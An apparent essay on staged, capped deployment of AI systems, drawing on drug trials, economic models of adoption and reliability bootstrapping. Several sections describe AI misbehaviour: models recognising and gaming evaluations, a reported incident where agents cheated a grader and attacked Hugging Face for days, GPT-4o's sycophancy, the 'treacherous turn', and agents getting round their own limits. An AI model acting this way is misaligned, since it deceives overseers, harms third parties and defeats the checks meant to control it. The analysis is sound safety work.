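Someone who starts natalizumab today takes the same antibody as the first trial patients, so infections in those patients were a warning to new users. AI developers replace their models within weeks or months, as they did in 2026, and the pace may be increasing. According to KTVU, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025.

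Suppose a flaw takes two years to appear and the developer replaces its model every three months. By the time the flaw appears in the first model, the developer will have released its ninth, and few people may still be using the first. The finding matters to users of the ninth model only if that model has the same flaw.

Regulators approve a generic drug without repeating the original trials if it delivers nearly the same amount of the active ingredient to the blood at nearly the same rate. The usual test requires the whole margin of error for that comparison to fall between 80 and 125 percent of the original drug's values. This works because pharmacologists have good reason to expect the same molecule at the same concentration to have the same effects.

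No comparable measurement exists for AI models. Two models can score the same on every test a developer runs and still behave differently outside those tests. A product may also change substantially while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

A small chance that each update will invalidate the earlier safety evidence adds up. If that chance is 10 percent and the developer updates the system every six weeks, the system will have about 17 updates in two years. The chance that the original evidence is still valid by then is 0.9^17, or about 17 percent. The 10 percent is invented, but the decline over time resembles the way a proof weakens as the period it covers grows.

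Developers have two advantages over drug companies. They can rerun every old test on a new model in days, and they can keep an old version available unchanged for customers who want it. Models from the same developer share much of their training, so a flaw in one may well be present in the next. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside the internal research model, although the research model drove most of it.

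That suggests evidence of harm carries over better than evidence of safety. If an old model failed in a certain way, the developer has a good reason to test the new one for the same failure. If the old model never failed, the new one may still do so, particularly if it can do things the old one could not. A reasonable rule of thumb might look like this:

| What the developer changed | How much the earlier evidence still counts |
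|---|---|
| Added a filter to the same model | Most of it, once the developer has tested the filter |
| Trained the same model further | Mainly for behaviour the developer has tested again |
| Gave the same model new permissions | Only for what the old permissions allowed |
| Replaced the model | Past failures show what to test; a clean record counts for little |

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe safety engineering as a cycle that should continue after a product reaches the market. This is sensible, but a developer that repeats short tests on each new version never observes any version for long. To detect a harm that takes two years to appear, someone has to keep one version in use for two years, or show that a newer version is similar enough to stand in for it. Developers could keep a version unchanged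 for that long, but at present few have a commercial reason to do so.

### Early users and harms that need scale

The first users of a drug can differ from later ones. Gefitinib, for example, turned out to be less safe in Japan than it had looked in patients elsewhere. But if later users are reasonably similar to the first, a drug that harms one in 100 of the first users will harm roughly one in 100 of the next million.

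In 2024, Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts about AI harms of this kind. They contacted 303 people and received 76 full responses, of which only about 8 percent came from industry. Many respondents thought that staged deployment could reveal unforeseen risks early and leave time to deal with them.

They also objected that some risks may appear only at a larger scale or with more varied users, that people who want to misuse a model can wait until everyone has access, and that the early stages may give false assurance if they miss a major risk. Uuk and colleagues did not include staged deployment among the eight measures they recommended as priorities, even though they had asked the experts to assume that every measure would be legally required and carried out well.

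The survey records expert opinions given before most of today's agents existed, but other work supports the point about scale. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that tests of a model's abilities are necessary but not enough. In their example of misinformation, testers can check whether a model makes factual errors, but whether people believe those errors depends on who uses the model and how an application presents its output. Any effect on public trust also depends on things outside the model, such as whether people can turn to fact-checking institutions.

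The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 shows how a staged test can fail even when its users are typical. The internal tests looked good, and the small share of ChatGPT users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and went ahead with the release.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and could encourage anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later said it had not been testing specifically for sycophancy before release. It also thought that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened an existing check on such behaviour.

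The trial probably failed because it was short and measured approval, not because it had too few users. Approval was a poor surrogate endpoint because people tend to like flattery, at least at first, so the flaw looked like an improvement. A trial ten times as large would probably have produced the same result with more confidence, whereas tracking users for months and recording how their decisions turned out might have produced a different one. Still, OpenAI could undo the change within days, which limited how long people were exposed.

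Other harms depend on the total number of people who use a product. Antibiotics are a clear example in medicine. One patient's course adds very little to the spread of resistant bacteria, but millions of courses add a great deal, and the people harmed may never have taken the drug. A trial of 5,000 patients could show that a new antibiotic works and causes few side effects, but not how fast resistance would spread if doctors prescribed it to everyone with a sore throat.

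A simple calculation shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose the harm arises when two users' agents deal with each other, and one pair in 100 million goes badly wrong. Among 5,000 users there are about 12.5 million pairs, so the expected number of bad outcomes is 0.125, and there is about a 12 percent chance of seeing any. With 500,000 users there are about 125 billion pairs and 1,250 expected bad outcomes. The number of users has grown 100 times and the harm 10,000 times. (In practice most agents would never meet, so the growth would be slower.)

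Researchers can test some of this on a smaller scale by giving the product to everyone in one place. Researchers in Niger gave young children an antibiotic in some villages and a placebo in others, and found more resistance in the villages that received the antibiotic. A developer could offer a model to a whole company or town. That would show how users and their agents affect each other, but not the effects on a national election or a financial market.

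The first half of this condition can therefore hold if a developer chooses varied early users and measures the right outcomes. The second half often fails. If a harm depends on total use, a cap prevents it while the cap is in place, but the developer learns little about what will happen after lifting the cap.

### Models that recognise a test

Patients may behave differently because they know they are in a trial, which is one reason investigators use placebos. But observation does not change how the drug itself acts. Fialuridine, for example, damaged mitochondria in the same way whether or not anyone was monitoring the patients.

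AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the evaluation about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may well have closed.

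OpenAI reports, for example, that some of the July agents read a paper and code that described how the evaluation graded answers. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some therefore went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

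In that case, thinking about the test made the agents behave worse. The bigger worry is a model that behaves better during a test than it will afterwards. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability *a* and always behaves well when it does. Otherwise it fails as often as it would in ordinary use. If *n* tests produce no failures, the rule of three limits the failure rate in ordinary use only to

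3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*))

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on the failure rate after 5,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 6 percent |
| All | No limit |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If an AI system's goals conflict with those of its developers, and it is capable enough to understand its situation, it will see that bad behaviour during testing would lead them to retrain it or shut it down. It will therefore behave well until it is too powerful for them to stop. Bostrom called this problem the "treacherous turn". A system with good goals would also behave well during testing, so the tests cannot distinguish between the two.

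Suppose that, before any tests, we think a model has an 80 percent chance of being sound, a 10 percent chance of being openly flawed, and a 10 percent chance of behaving well only until it has an opportunity to cause harm. Once many clean tests have ruled out open flaws, the chance that the model is sound rises to about 89 percent, but the chance that it will cause harm when it has the opportunity also rises, to about 11 percent. More clean tests of the same kind will not change either figure.

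Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but their argument does not depend on deliberate deception. They argue that developers can only test a system before it is powerful enough to overcome them, whereas the safety measures have to work after that point. Conditions will be different by then, so training that produced good behaviour earlier may no longer work, and nobody would get a second try if it failed. On this view, widening access in small steps does not help enough, because one of the steps will make the system too powerful to stop.

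Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2022 that developers may have to get things right on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can still learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. Weaker models can show the same kinds of misbehaviour as stronger ones, and researchers can study how it arises and which remedies work. The July incident partly supports him. The agents attacked before they could avoid discovery, and they often wrote out their reasoning in plain language, including doubts about whether they had permission.

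One investigator of the incident, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, is less reassured, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The known incidents are also the ones that models failed to hide, so they are weak evidence about models that hide things well.

Another reply is to stop relying on the model's good behaviour. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, have proposed testing whether safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to defeat them. One team gets a model to misbehave as effectively as possible, and another tries to catch it. If the safeguards hold, it matters less whether the model is sincere. This avoids much of Bostrom's problem, because the result depends on what the model can do. But the testers have to draw out the model's full ability, and a model that recognised the test might hold back. The approach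 also stops working once a model can beat any safeguard its developers can build.

How much this matters depends on the system. A program that sorts X-ray images does not need to understand its situation, so a staged release can test it much as it would test a drug. For the most capable agents, a clean record under tight limits is good evidence of how they behave under those limits, but weaker evidence of what they will do without them. The evidence is stronger when each step changes little, since the model then faces nearly the same situation as before. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a step the developers consider small could still be decisive for the model, and that testing beforehand cannot completely rule this out.

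## When does holding back a technology slow the learning it waits for?

Restricting a new product allows time to find out whether it is harmful. But some harms are discovered only through use, so a restriction that reduces use also delays their discovery.

David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, the diseases that asbestos causes can take decades to appear, and by the time they did, builders had put asbestos into many homes and schools.

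Limited exposure is an attempt to avoid Collingridge's dilemma by letting enough people use a technology that its effects become visible, but few enough that someone can still stop it. Whether this works depends on where the information comes from and how much of the harm people can undo.

### The value of keeping an option open

Two papers from 1974 explain why waiting can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered the development of wild land, and Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Because clearing the forest is irreversible, only a planner who spares it this year can still choose next year whether to build the road. Planners who overlook this will make irreversible choices too readily, even if they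 don't mind risk.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn more while waiting.

Suppose a developer can release an AI system now or in a year. The system would provide 10 units of benefit in the first year. There is an 80 percent chance that it is safe and provides another 50 units in later years, and a 20 percent chance that it does 100 units of harm in those years instead. Nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Laboratory research will show within the year whether it is safe.

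Releasing now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30 units on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, because the developer loses the first year's benefit but never releases a harmful system. Waiting is better here only because so much of the harm is irreversible. If the developer could recall most copies after a year, reducing the later harm from 100 units to 25, releasing now would be worth 45 and waiting would still be worth 40.

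If the harm is again 100 units but only use can reveal it, the developer knows nothing new after a year of waiting. A release at that point is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, and the delay has lost 10 units.

| Situation | Release to everyone now | Wait a year | Release to 5 percent now, the rest in a year if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the harm; 100 units of harm | 30 | 40 | 39.5 |
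| Research reveals the harm; 25 units of harm | 45 | 40 | 40.25 |
| Only use reveals the harm; 100 units of harm | 30 | 20 | 39.5 |

A small first release is attractive when nobody knows where the information will come from. In the last column, it is almost as good as waiting in the first row and much better than either alternative in the third. But the 39.5 in the third row is based on the assumptions that the harm appears within a year and that 5 percent of users are enough to reveal it.

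### Testing first or watching afterwards

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, ask how much a regulator should learn before approval and how much afterwards. In their model, evidence gradually accumulates about whether a product is good or bad for society. A firm pays for tests before approval. Learning continues afterwards at no direct cost, but the public suffers if the product is bad.

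The best policy has three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. Before approval, the planner tests the product, abandoning it if the probability falls below the lowest threshold and approving it if the probability reaches the highest. After approval, the planner withdraws it if the probability falls below the middle threshold. A product may therefore stay on sale with evidence that would have been too weak to get it approved, because before approval the planner can also test it without exposing the public.

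An unregulated firm in this model would skip the tests, launch immediately and never withdraw, since it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. One remedy is liability, which makes the firm pay for harm. Whether the regulator should use it depends mainly on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, firms test too many doubtful products, and liability helps by discouraging this. If the benefit is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability would discourage worthwhile research, so the regulator should drop liability and set easier standards for both approval and withdrawal.

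The model by Henry and colleagues suits products whose problems start to show soon after launch. They assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate once the product is on sale, and that withdrawal ends the losses. Neither assumption holds for a harm that takes two years to appear. The early evidence would be misleadingly good, and harm from earlier use would continue after withdrawal. Approval in the model is also all or nothing, so the model cannot show what a cap on early exposure would add.

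Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that reveal information only once they are under way and are hard to undo. They ask when a regulator should promise in advance not to reconsider an approval. Such a promise may suit some mergers, but it would be a poor choice for a product whose harms might appear late.

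### Does information come with time or with use?

The main disagreement about AI is over how fast to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) favours slow adoption, while Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) often favours fast adoption. Their conclusions differ mostly because they assume different things about learning.

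Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society becomes more confident in the new technology as time passes without a disaster, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted it.

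The best approach is then to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. In one illustration, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent at first, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities.

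These schedules are long largely because people learn slowly in the example. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen only from 20 to 13 percent, and after 20 years it is 8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman say the right parameters are hugely uncertain, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the number of years.

Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could slow them down. A regulator could also let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep high-risk ones out until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone.

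Gans uses two periods and assumes that only use can reveal the harm. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If people can abandon the technology later, Gans finds that full adoption straight away is best when

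μ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, the limit is about 39 percent, compared with 25 percent if there were no chance to learn. So a planner who thinks the technology is probably safe, but expects it to do more harm than good on average, may still want everyone to adopt it to find out whether it is safe.

The same numbers allow a direct comparison. The table gives the best share of the economy to adopt the technology in the first period, at two different probabilities of harm. Where information comes with time, there is a 50 percent chance of discovering a real harm in the first period. (Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft do not match their derivations, so these figures come from the payoffs he sets out.)

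| How information arrives | Can people abandon the technology? | 20 percent chance of harm | 26 percent chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With use | Yes | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| With use | No | 69 percent | 47 percent |
| With time | Yes | 100 percent | None |
| With time | No | None | None |

The first row of the table shows Gans's strongest case for speed, and the last row shows Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay. When use is the only way to learn but adoption can't be reversed, partial adoption is best at both probabilities. Of the cases in the table, this is the closest to the situation staged deployment is meant for.

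Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools could not give up language models even after the models had clearly harmed learning. Gans points out that a laboratory study cannot show how the models will change the way students work, since some may lose motivation while others benefit from individual tutoring. Both points seem right, which would put schools in the second row. It would make sense to introduce the models in some schools, compare their students with students at other schools, and wait before adding more.

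Other risks are closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that learning doesn't depend on widespread use. Researchers can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen without releasing the model to the public, and it would be reckless to find out through general use. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early use may speed up learning and leave that question for later work.

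### Free experimentation up to a hard limit

In both of those models, the planner sees all the evidence. An AI developer usually knows more about its system than a regulator does, and has reasons to present the system favourably. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that would work tolerably well whatever the developer might privately learn. They assume that development is irreversible, and that the developer learns as it goes and wants to develop the technology further than the regulator does.

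They propose a fixed fee to take part, no extra charge for each step of development, and a limit at which the developer must stop. This limit maximizes the expected joint benefit to the developer and the regulator, given what they both know at the start.

Below the limit, the developer should be free to react to what it finds. It is more eager to continue than the regulator, so any news bad enough to make it stop would make the regulator want to stop too. But a charge for each step could make the developer stop when the regulator would want it to continue.

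The limit exists because a developer's decision to continue is harder to interpret than a decision to stop. Suppose the next step brings a gain of 1 to both the developer and society if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the developer loses 1 and society loses 4. The developer will continue as long as it puts the chance of harm below 50 percent, but society would want it to stop once the chance exceeds 20 percent. A regulator who sees only that the developer is continuing cannot tell whether it puts the chance at 40 percent or 4 percent.

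Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, the worst-case results can be arbitrarily bad. The dangerous pattern is a long period without bad news, which keeps the developer just confident enough to continue. A harm that takes a long time to appear would produce the same pattern.

If the regulator can learn too, the limit should change, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. This supports raising the exposure limit when the regulator has evidence it can check, but not when only the developer has become more confident. The result depends heavily on the regulator preparing for the worst case, as it does under Manski's rule for drugs. A regulator with a good idea of what the developer is likely to learn might do better with a more flexible rule.

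### More users do not make two years pass faster

None of these models is built around a fixed delay between exposure and harm. In Gans's model, wider use raises the chance of discovering the harm by the end of the first period. If the harm takes longer than that to appear, that chance is zero however many people use the technology, and the argument for fast adoption no longer holds.

The hypothetical drug from earlier sections harms one in 1,000 users 24 months after their first dose. If 5,000 people start it on the same day, we would expect five cases at month 24. If a million start that day, we would expect 1,000 cases, also at month 24.

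In reality latency varies, so a larger group will usually produce its first case sooner. Suppose latency is normally distributed, averaging 24 months with a standard deviation of four. The first of five cases would then come at around month 19, and the first of 1,000 at around month 11. Adding 995,000 users brings the first warning forward by about eight months, and the drug harms 995 more people. This estimate overstates the advantage, because doctors could easily overlook one unusual illness among a million scattered patients.

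Having more users helps reveal rare harms, and following them for longer helps reveal late ones. Keeping everyone off a drug for a year delays the appearance of a late harm by a year, because the latency period starts at first use. The best way to find such a harm early is to let a modest number of people start as soon as the risk to them is acceptable, and to follow them while others wait. Natalizumab's case roughly fits this pattern.

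For AI, this means running one version of a system for a long time in a limited but varied set of places. A developer can speed up some of this work by simulating months of operation in days, but only for harms that depend on the number of steps the system takes. Simulation will not show how an employee's skills change after two years of relying on the system.

### The case for frequent releases

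Developers often argue that they learn most by releasing models early and often. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. The most obvious benefit is that the public finds problems that testers miss, as ChatGPT's first users did within a day. Frequent releases also make each change smaller, which leaves fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong. If capabilities grow steadily, releasing a model every three months instead of once a year makes each jump a quarter of the size.

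This argument works well for harms that appear quickly and that the developer can reverse. OpenAI, for example, found and withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. The argument is much weaker for harms that appear late, because no version stays in use for long. Frequent releases also don't have to be wide, since a developer could give each new version to a small group within weeks and still hold back general release.

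A related argument is that gradual release gives everyone else time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread to a given extent. The paper lists staged release among the ways to control that spread and describes what society could do in the meantime.

One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into giving away access to its systems. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise such emails, and limit how many employees can open sensitive files. It could also plant false documents so that stolen information is less useful.

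The time that restrictions provide is limited. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Many developers, some less careful, may soon offer a capability that one careful developer controls today.

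Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues mention that road deaths among British pedestrians rose, then fell as speed limits, safety campaigns and greater caution took effect. If a developer holds back a model for two months and nobody uses the time to strengthen their defences, the delay only postpones the harm. People tend to prepare for dangers they have seen, which is in some tension with the case for restriction. A limited release can also help people prepare if the developer publishes what went wrong.

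### Waiting alone

A developer that holds back alone may lose customers without preventing much harm, because the people who would have used its product may use a rival's model with the same flaw. The developer can learn from what happens to its rivals' users, but this gives every company a reason to let another look for problems first, even though none wants to be the last to sell. Anthropic's voluntary delays of a few weeks are short partly for this reason.

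Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating the product's harms. Research into harms makes the firm less likely to succeed, so when firms compete for a whole market, each does less of this research than a monopolist would. They cite a finding that nearly 90 percent of AI companies do no research into responsible AI.

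Total research may still rise because more firms are looking. Suppose a monopolist has a 40 percent chance of discovering a harm. If two competitors each have an independent 25 percent chance, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 percent. With three competitors at 15 percent each, that chance is about 39 percent. Figueroa and colleagues find that total research is more likely to rise when luck largely decides who wins the market, because a firm then loses less by diverting some of its effort to research.

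They also find that regulation can remove the incentive to look. If a regulator allows a product whose harms are unknown but fines the firm once someone proves a harm, a firm that investigates can only lose. Allowing the regulator to ban a product without proof of harm can restore the incentive, because the firm may then need evidence to stay on the market. An exposure cap that rises only when the firm supplies evidence should have a similar effect, without keeping the product from everyone. (The model fits products that firms cannot easily modify, so it may overstate the problem for AI developers that can fix what they find.)

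A rule that applies to every developer removes most of the commercial disadvantage of waiting to release a model. But if the rule keeps all new models away from users, no developer can learn from another's experience, and harms that appear only in use will still be unknown when the rule expires.

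## What would a staged schedule look like for an AI system verified over a short horizon?

Suppose a developer has shown that each copy of an AI system has at most a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a week of operation, but nothing about longer periods. A week is close to what outside testers get with real models. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the biosecurity group SecureBio spent eight days on GPT-5.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

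If 1,000 copies run for 52 weeks, they complete 52,000 copy-weeks, and the guarantee allows up to 5.2 expected failures. Fifty copies complete 2,600 copy-weeks in the same period, which allows up to 0.26. These limits hold even if the copies do not fail independently, because expected numbers add up either way. But if all the copies always fail together, the chance of a failure during the year is about 0.5 percent whether 50 or 1,000 copies run, so the cap limits how many copies fail at once but does not make a failure less likely.

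The guarantee may also be wrong. Strigini (2025), a software reliability researcher, gives an example about airliners. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10 percent have a one in 100 chance. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a new model is faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. Similarly, if there is a 10 percent chance that our AI system fails on average once in 100 weeks instead of once in 10,000, the expected number of failures among 50 copies in a year rises from 0.26 to 2.8. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which the safety assessment was badly wrong.

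### When the weekly guarantee does not renew

Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 is valid only if every week starts from a state that the proof covers. Suppose the proof assumes an empty memory and fixed permissions, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance per week of leaving those conditions, perhaps because an employee gave it a new password. Among 50 copies, up to 2.9 on average could then fail or leave the covered conditions within a year. The guarantee places no limit on what a copy does after that.

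Memory is an obvious way this can happen. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a system with persistent memory can carry a mistaken assumption from one session to the next, even if its underlying model never changes. The environment can change too. If an AI system approves invoices, for example, dishonest suppliers may gradually learn what kind of invoice it accepts.

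Long runs can cause trouble even without a change in memory or permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited number of employees. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it addressed this with further training.

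A developer can deal with much of this by resetting each copy every week, which means clearing its memory, cancelling its passwords and restarting it from a clean version. This makes the system less useful, since it forgets what it has learned about its users. A reset does not change anything outside the system, including messages to other agents like those in the July incident at OpenAI. It also cannot restore the skills an employee has lost by no longer checking the system's work.

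### How a clean record can justify wider use

Some systems can't be tested enough in advance to show that they are safe. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) discusses the example of self-driving cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. If it was already 90 percent confident that the car was 100 times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles would be enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles by then.

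Bishop and colleagues therefore ask a company to show only that its fleet of cars will probably have no mishap over a stated amount of future driving, rather than that the cars are safe in general. If the fleet completes that driving safely, the company can justify a longer period, and so on, in a process the researchers call bootstrapping confidence.

The calculation starts with a prior, which is a judgement about the system made before it operates. A complete probability distribution for the failure rate is hard to justify, so an assessor gives only limits on it, and the calculation uses the worst distribution within those limits. In a simple version, the assessor gives a probability θ that the system is so safe that it will practically never cause a mishap. If it isn't that safe, it has some unknown chance *q* of a mishap on each run.

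After *N* runs without a mishap, the chance of at least one mishap in the next *m* runs is

(1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^*N* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^*N*)

The numerator is the chance that the system is unsafe, gets through the first *N* runs, and then fails. The denominator is the chance of a clean record so far. Nobody knows *q*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the largest result. That value is moderate, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed already and a slightly dangerous one would probably not fail soon. With θ at 90 percent, the results are as follows.

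| Length of the next period | Highest chance of a mishap in it |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the record so far | 0.4 percent |
| Equal to the record so far | 2.6 percent |
| Three times the record | 4.9 percent |
| Ten times the record | 7.3 percent |
| Any length, with no record at all | 10 percent |

If we accept a 5 percent risk, each period can be about three times as long as the whole record before it. Bishop and colleagues call this limit the confidence horizon and warn that a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If 50 copies run for a year without a mishap, the next period can be about 8,100 copy-weeks long. The same 50 copies would take more than three years to reach that limit, but 1,000 copies would take only eight weeks.

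The last row of the table shows that this method cannot justify the first step. A system with no record might fail on its first run, so something other than its record has to limit the damage at the start.

The method also assumes that runs are independent and equally risky. Bishop and colleagues think this is a tolerable approximation for rare road accidents, but it is weaker for copies of a single AI model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that a car's successive miles are independent. The assessor's confidence can then approach certainty after a record that includes some failures, but may stay lower after a perfect record, because an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the outcomes are linked.

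Delayed harm is a more serious problem, because the calculation counts a run as safe once it ends without a visible mishap. An assessor should count only runs old enough for the harm to have appeared, just as an assessor of a new drug should count only users who took it long enough ago.

The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides when a car should intervene. If the log records only that the software failed, an assessor cannot tell whether it braked for no reason or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can be dangerously optimistic.

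### A four-stage example

A hypothetical AI agent handles suppliers' invoices, with each copy working for one office. The one-in-10,000 weekly guarantee applies to serious failures, defined here as paying the wrong party or leaking confidential data. Each copy is reset every week and keeps only a supplier list that an employee has checked.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
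| What the cap limits | Permissions: the agent only drafts payments | Actions: 20 payments a week per copy, up to $200 each | Copies, with the same payment limits | Copies, with the same payment limits |
| Number of copies | 50 | 50 | 150 | 600 |
| Hold period | 12 weeks | 52 weeks | 52 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Failures the guarantee allows | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| Evidence needed to widen | No draft that would have been a serious failure; staff catch planted false invoices | No serious failure; auditors check the accounts again three months later | The same in varied offices, with no decline in staff skills | The same, with more than three years of follow-up in the first 50 offices |
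| What triggers a pull-back | Any attempt to exceed permissions stops every copy | Any serious failure returns every copy to drafting | The same; a decline in staff skills returns the agent to 50 offices | The same; a decline in staff skills returns the agent to 150 offices |
| Harms left untested | Any that need real payments | Slow changes among staff and suppliers | Rare harms, and those that take more than two years | Effects once most companies use the agent |

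The 50 copies start with a record of drafting payments but no useful record of making them, so the second stage limits how much they can pay out. Even if every copy failed for a whole week, together they could pay out at most $200,000. The bank should enforce this limit, since an agent might find a way around one built into its own software. The limit would not contain a data leak, so the agent should also have access to as little confidential data as possible.

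From then on, only the number of copies changes, and each stage stays just within the confidence horizon. The 2,600 copy-weeks in stage two are enough to justify the 7,800 in stage three, and the 10,400 in those two stages are enough to justify the 31,200 in stage four. If the agent failed as often as the guarantee allows, and its copies failed independently, there would be about a 98 percent chance of at least one failure before the schedule ended. The schedule would probably stop such an agent before general release, which seems right, since 1,000 copies of it would fail about five times a year.

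A pull-back rule needs a default for uncertain cases. OpenAI adopted a sensible one in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, which is the same idea as a small first stage.

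Investigators need reliable records after an alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter. Such records would be useful for the invoice agent too, although OpenAI's recommendations apply only to a stage of training, not to deployment.

### Offices without the agent

Failures that leave a clear record, such as a wrong payment, are fairly easy to count. To detect slow changes, the developer also needs offices without the agent. It could recruit 100 offices, choose 50 at random to use the agent, and ask the others to wait. Every few months, testers would plant false invoices in both groups and see how many the staff caught.

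Suppose staff without the agent catch 80 percent of the planted invoices, and staff who have relied on the agent for a year catch 70 percent. With 20 planted invoices in each of 100 offices, this difference would be about five times its standard error, or nearly four times if results within an office have a correlation of 0.05. A comparison of this size could detect a moderate loss of skill, but it would provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in 10,000 weeks.

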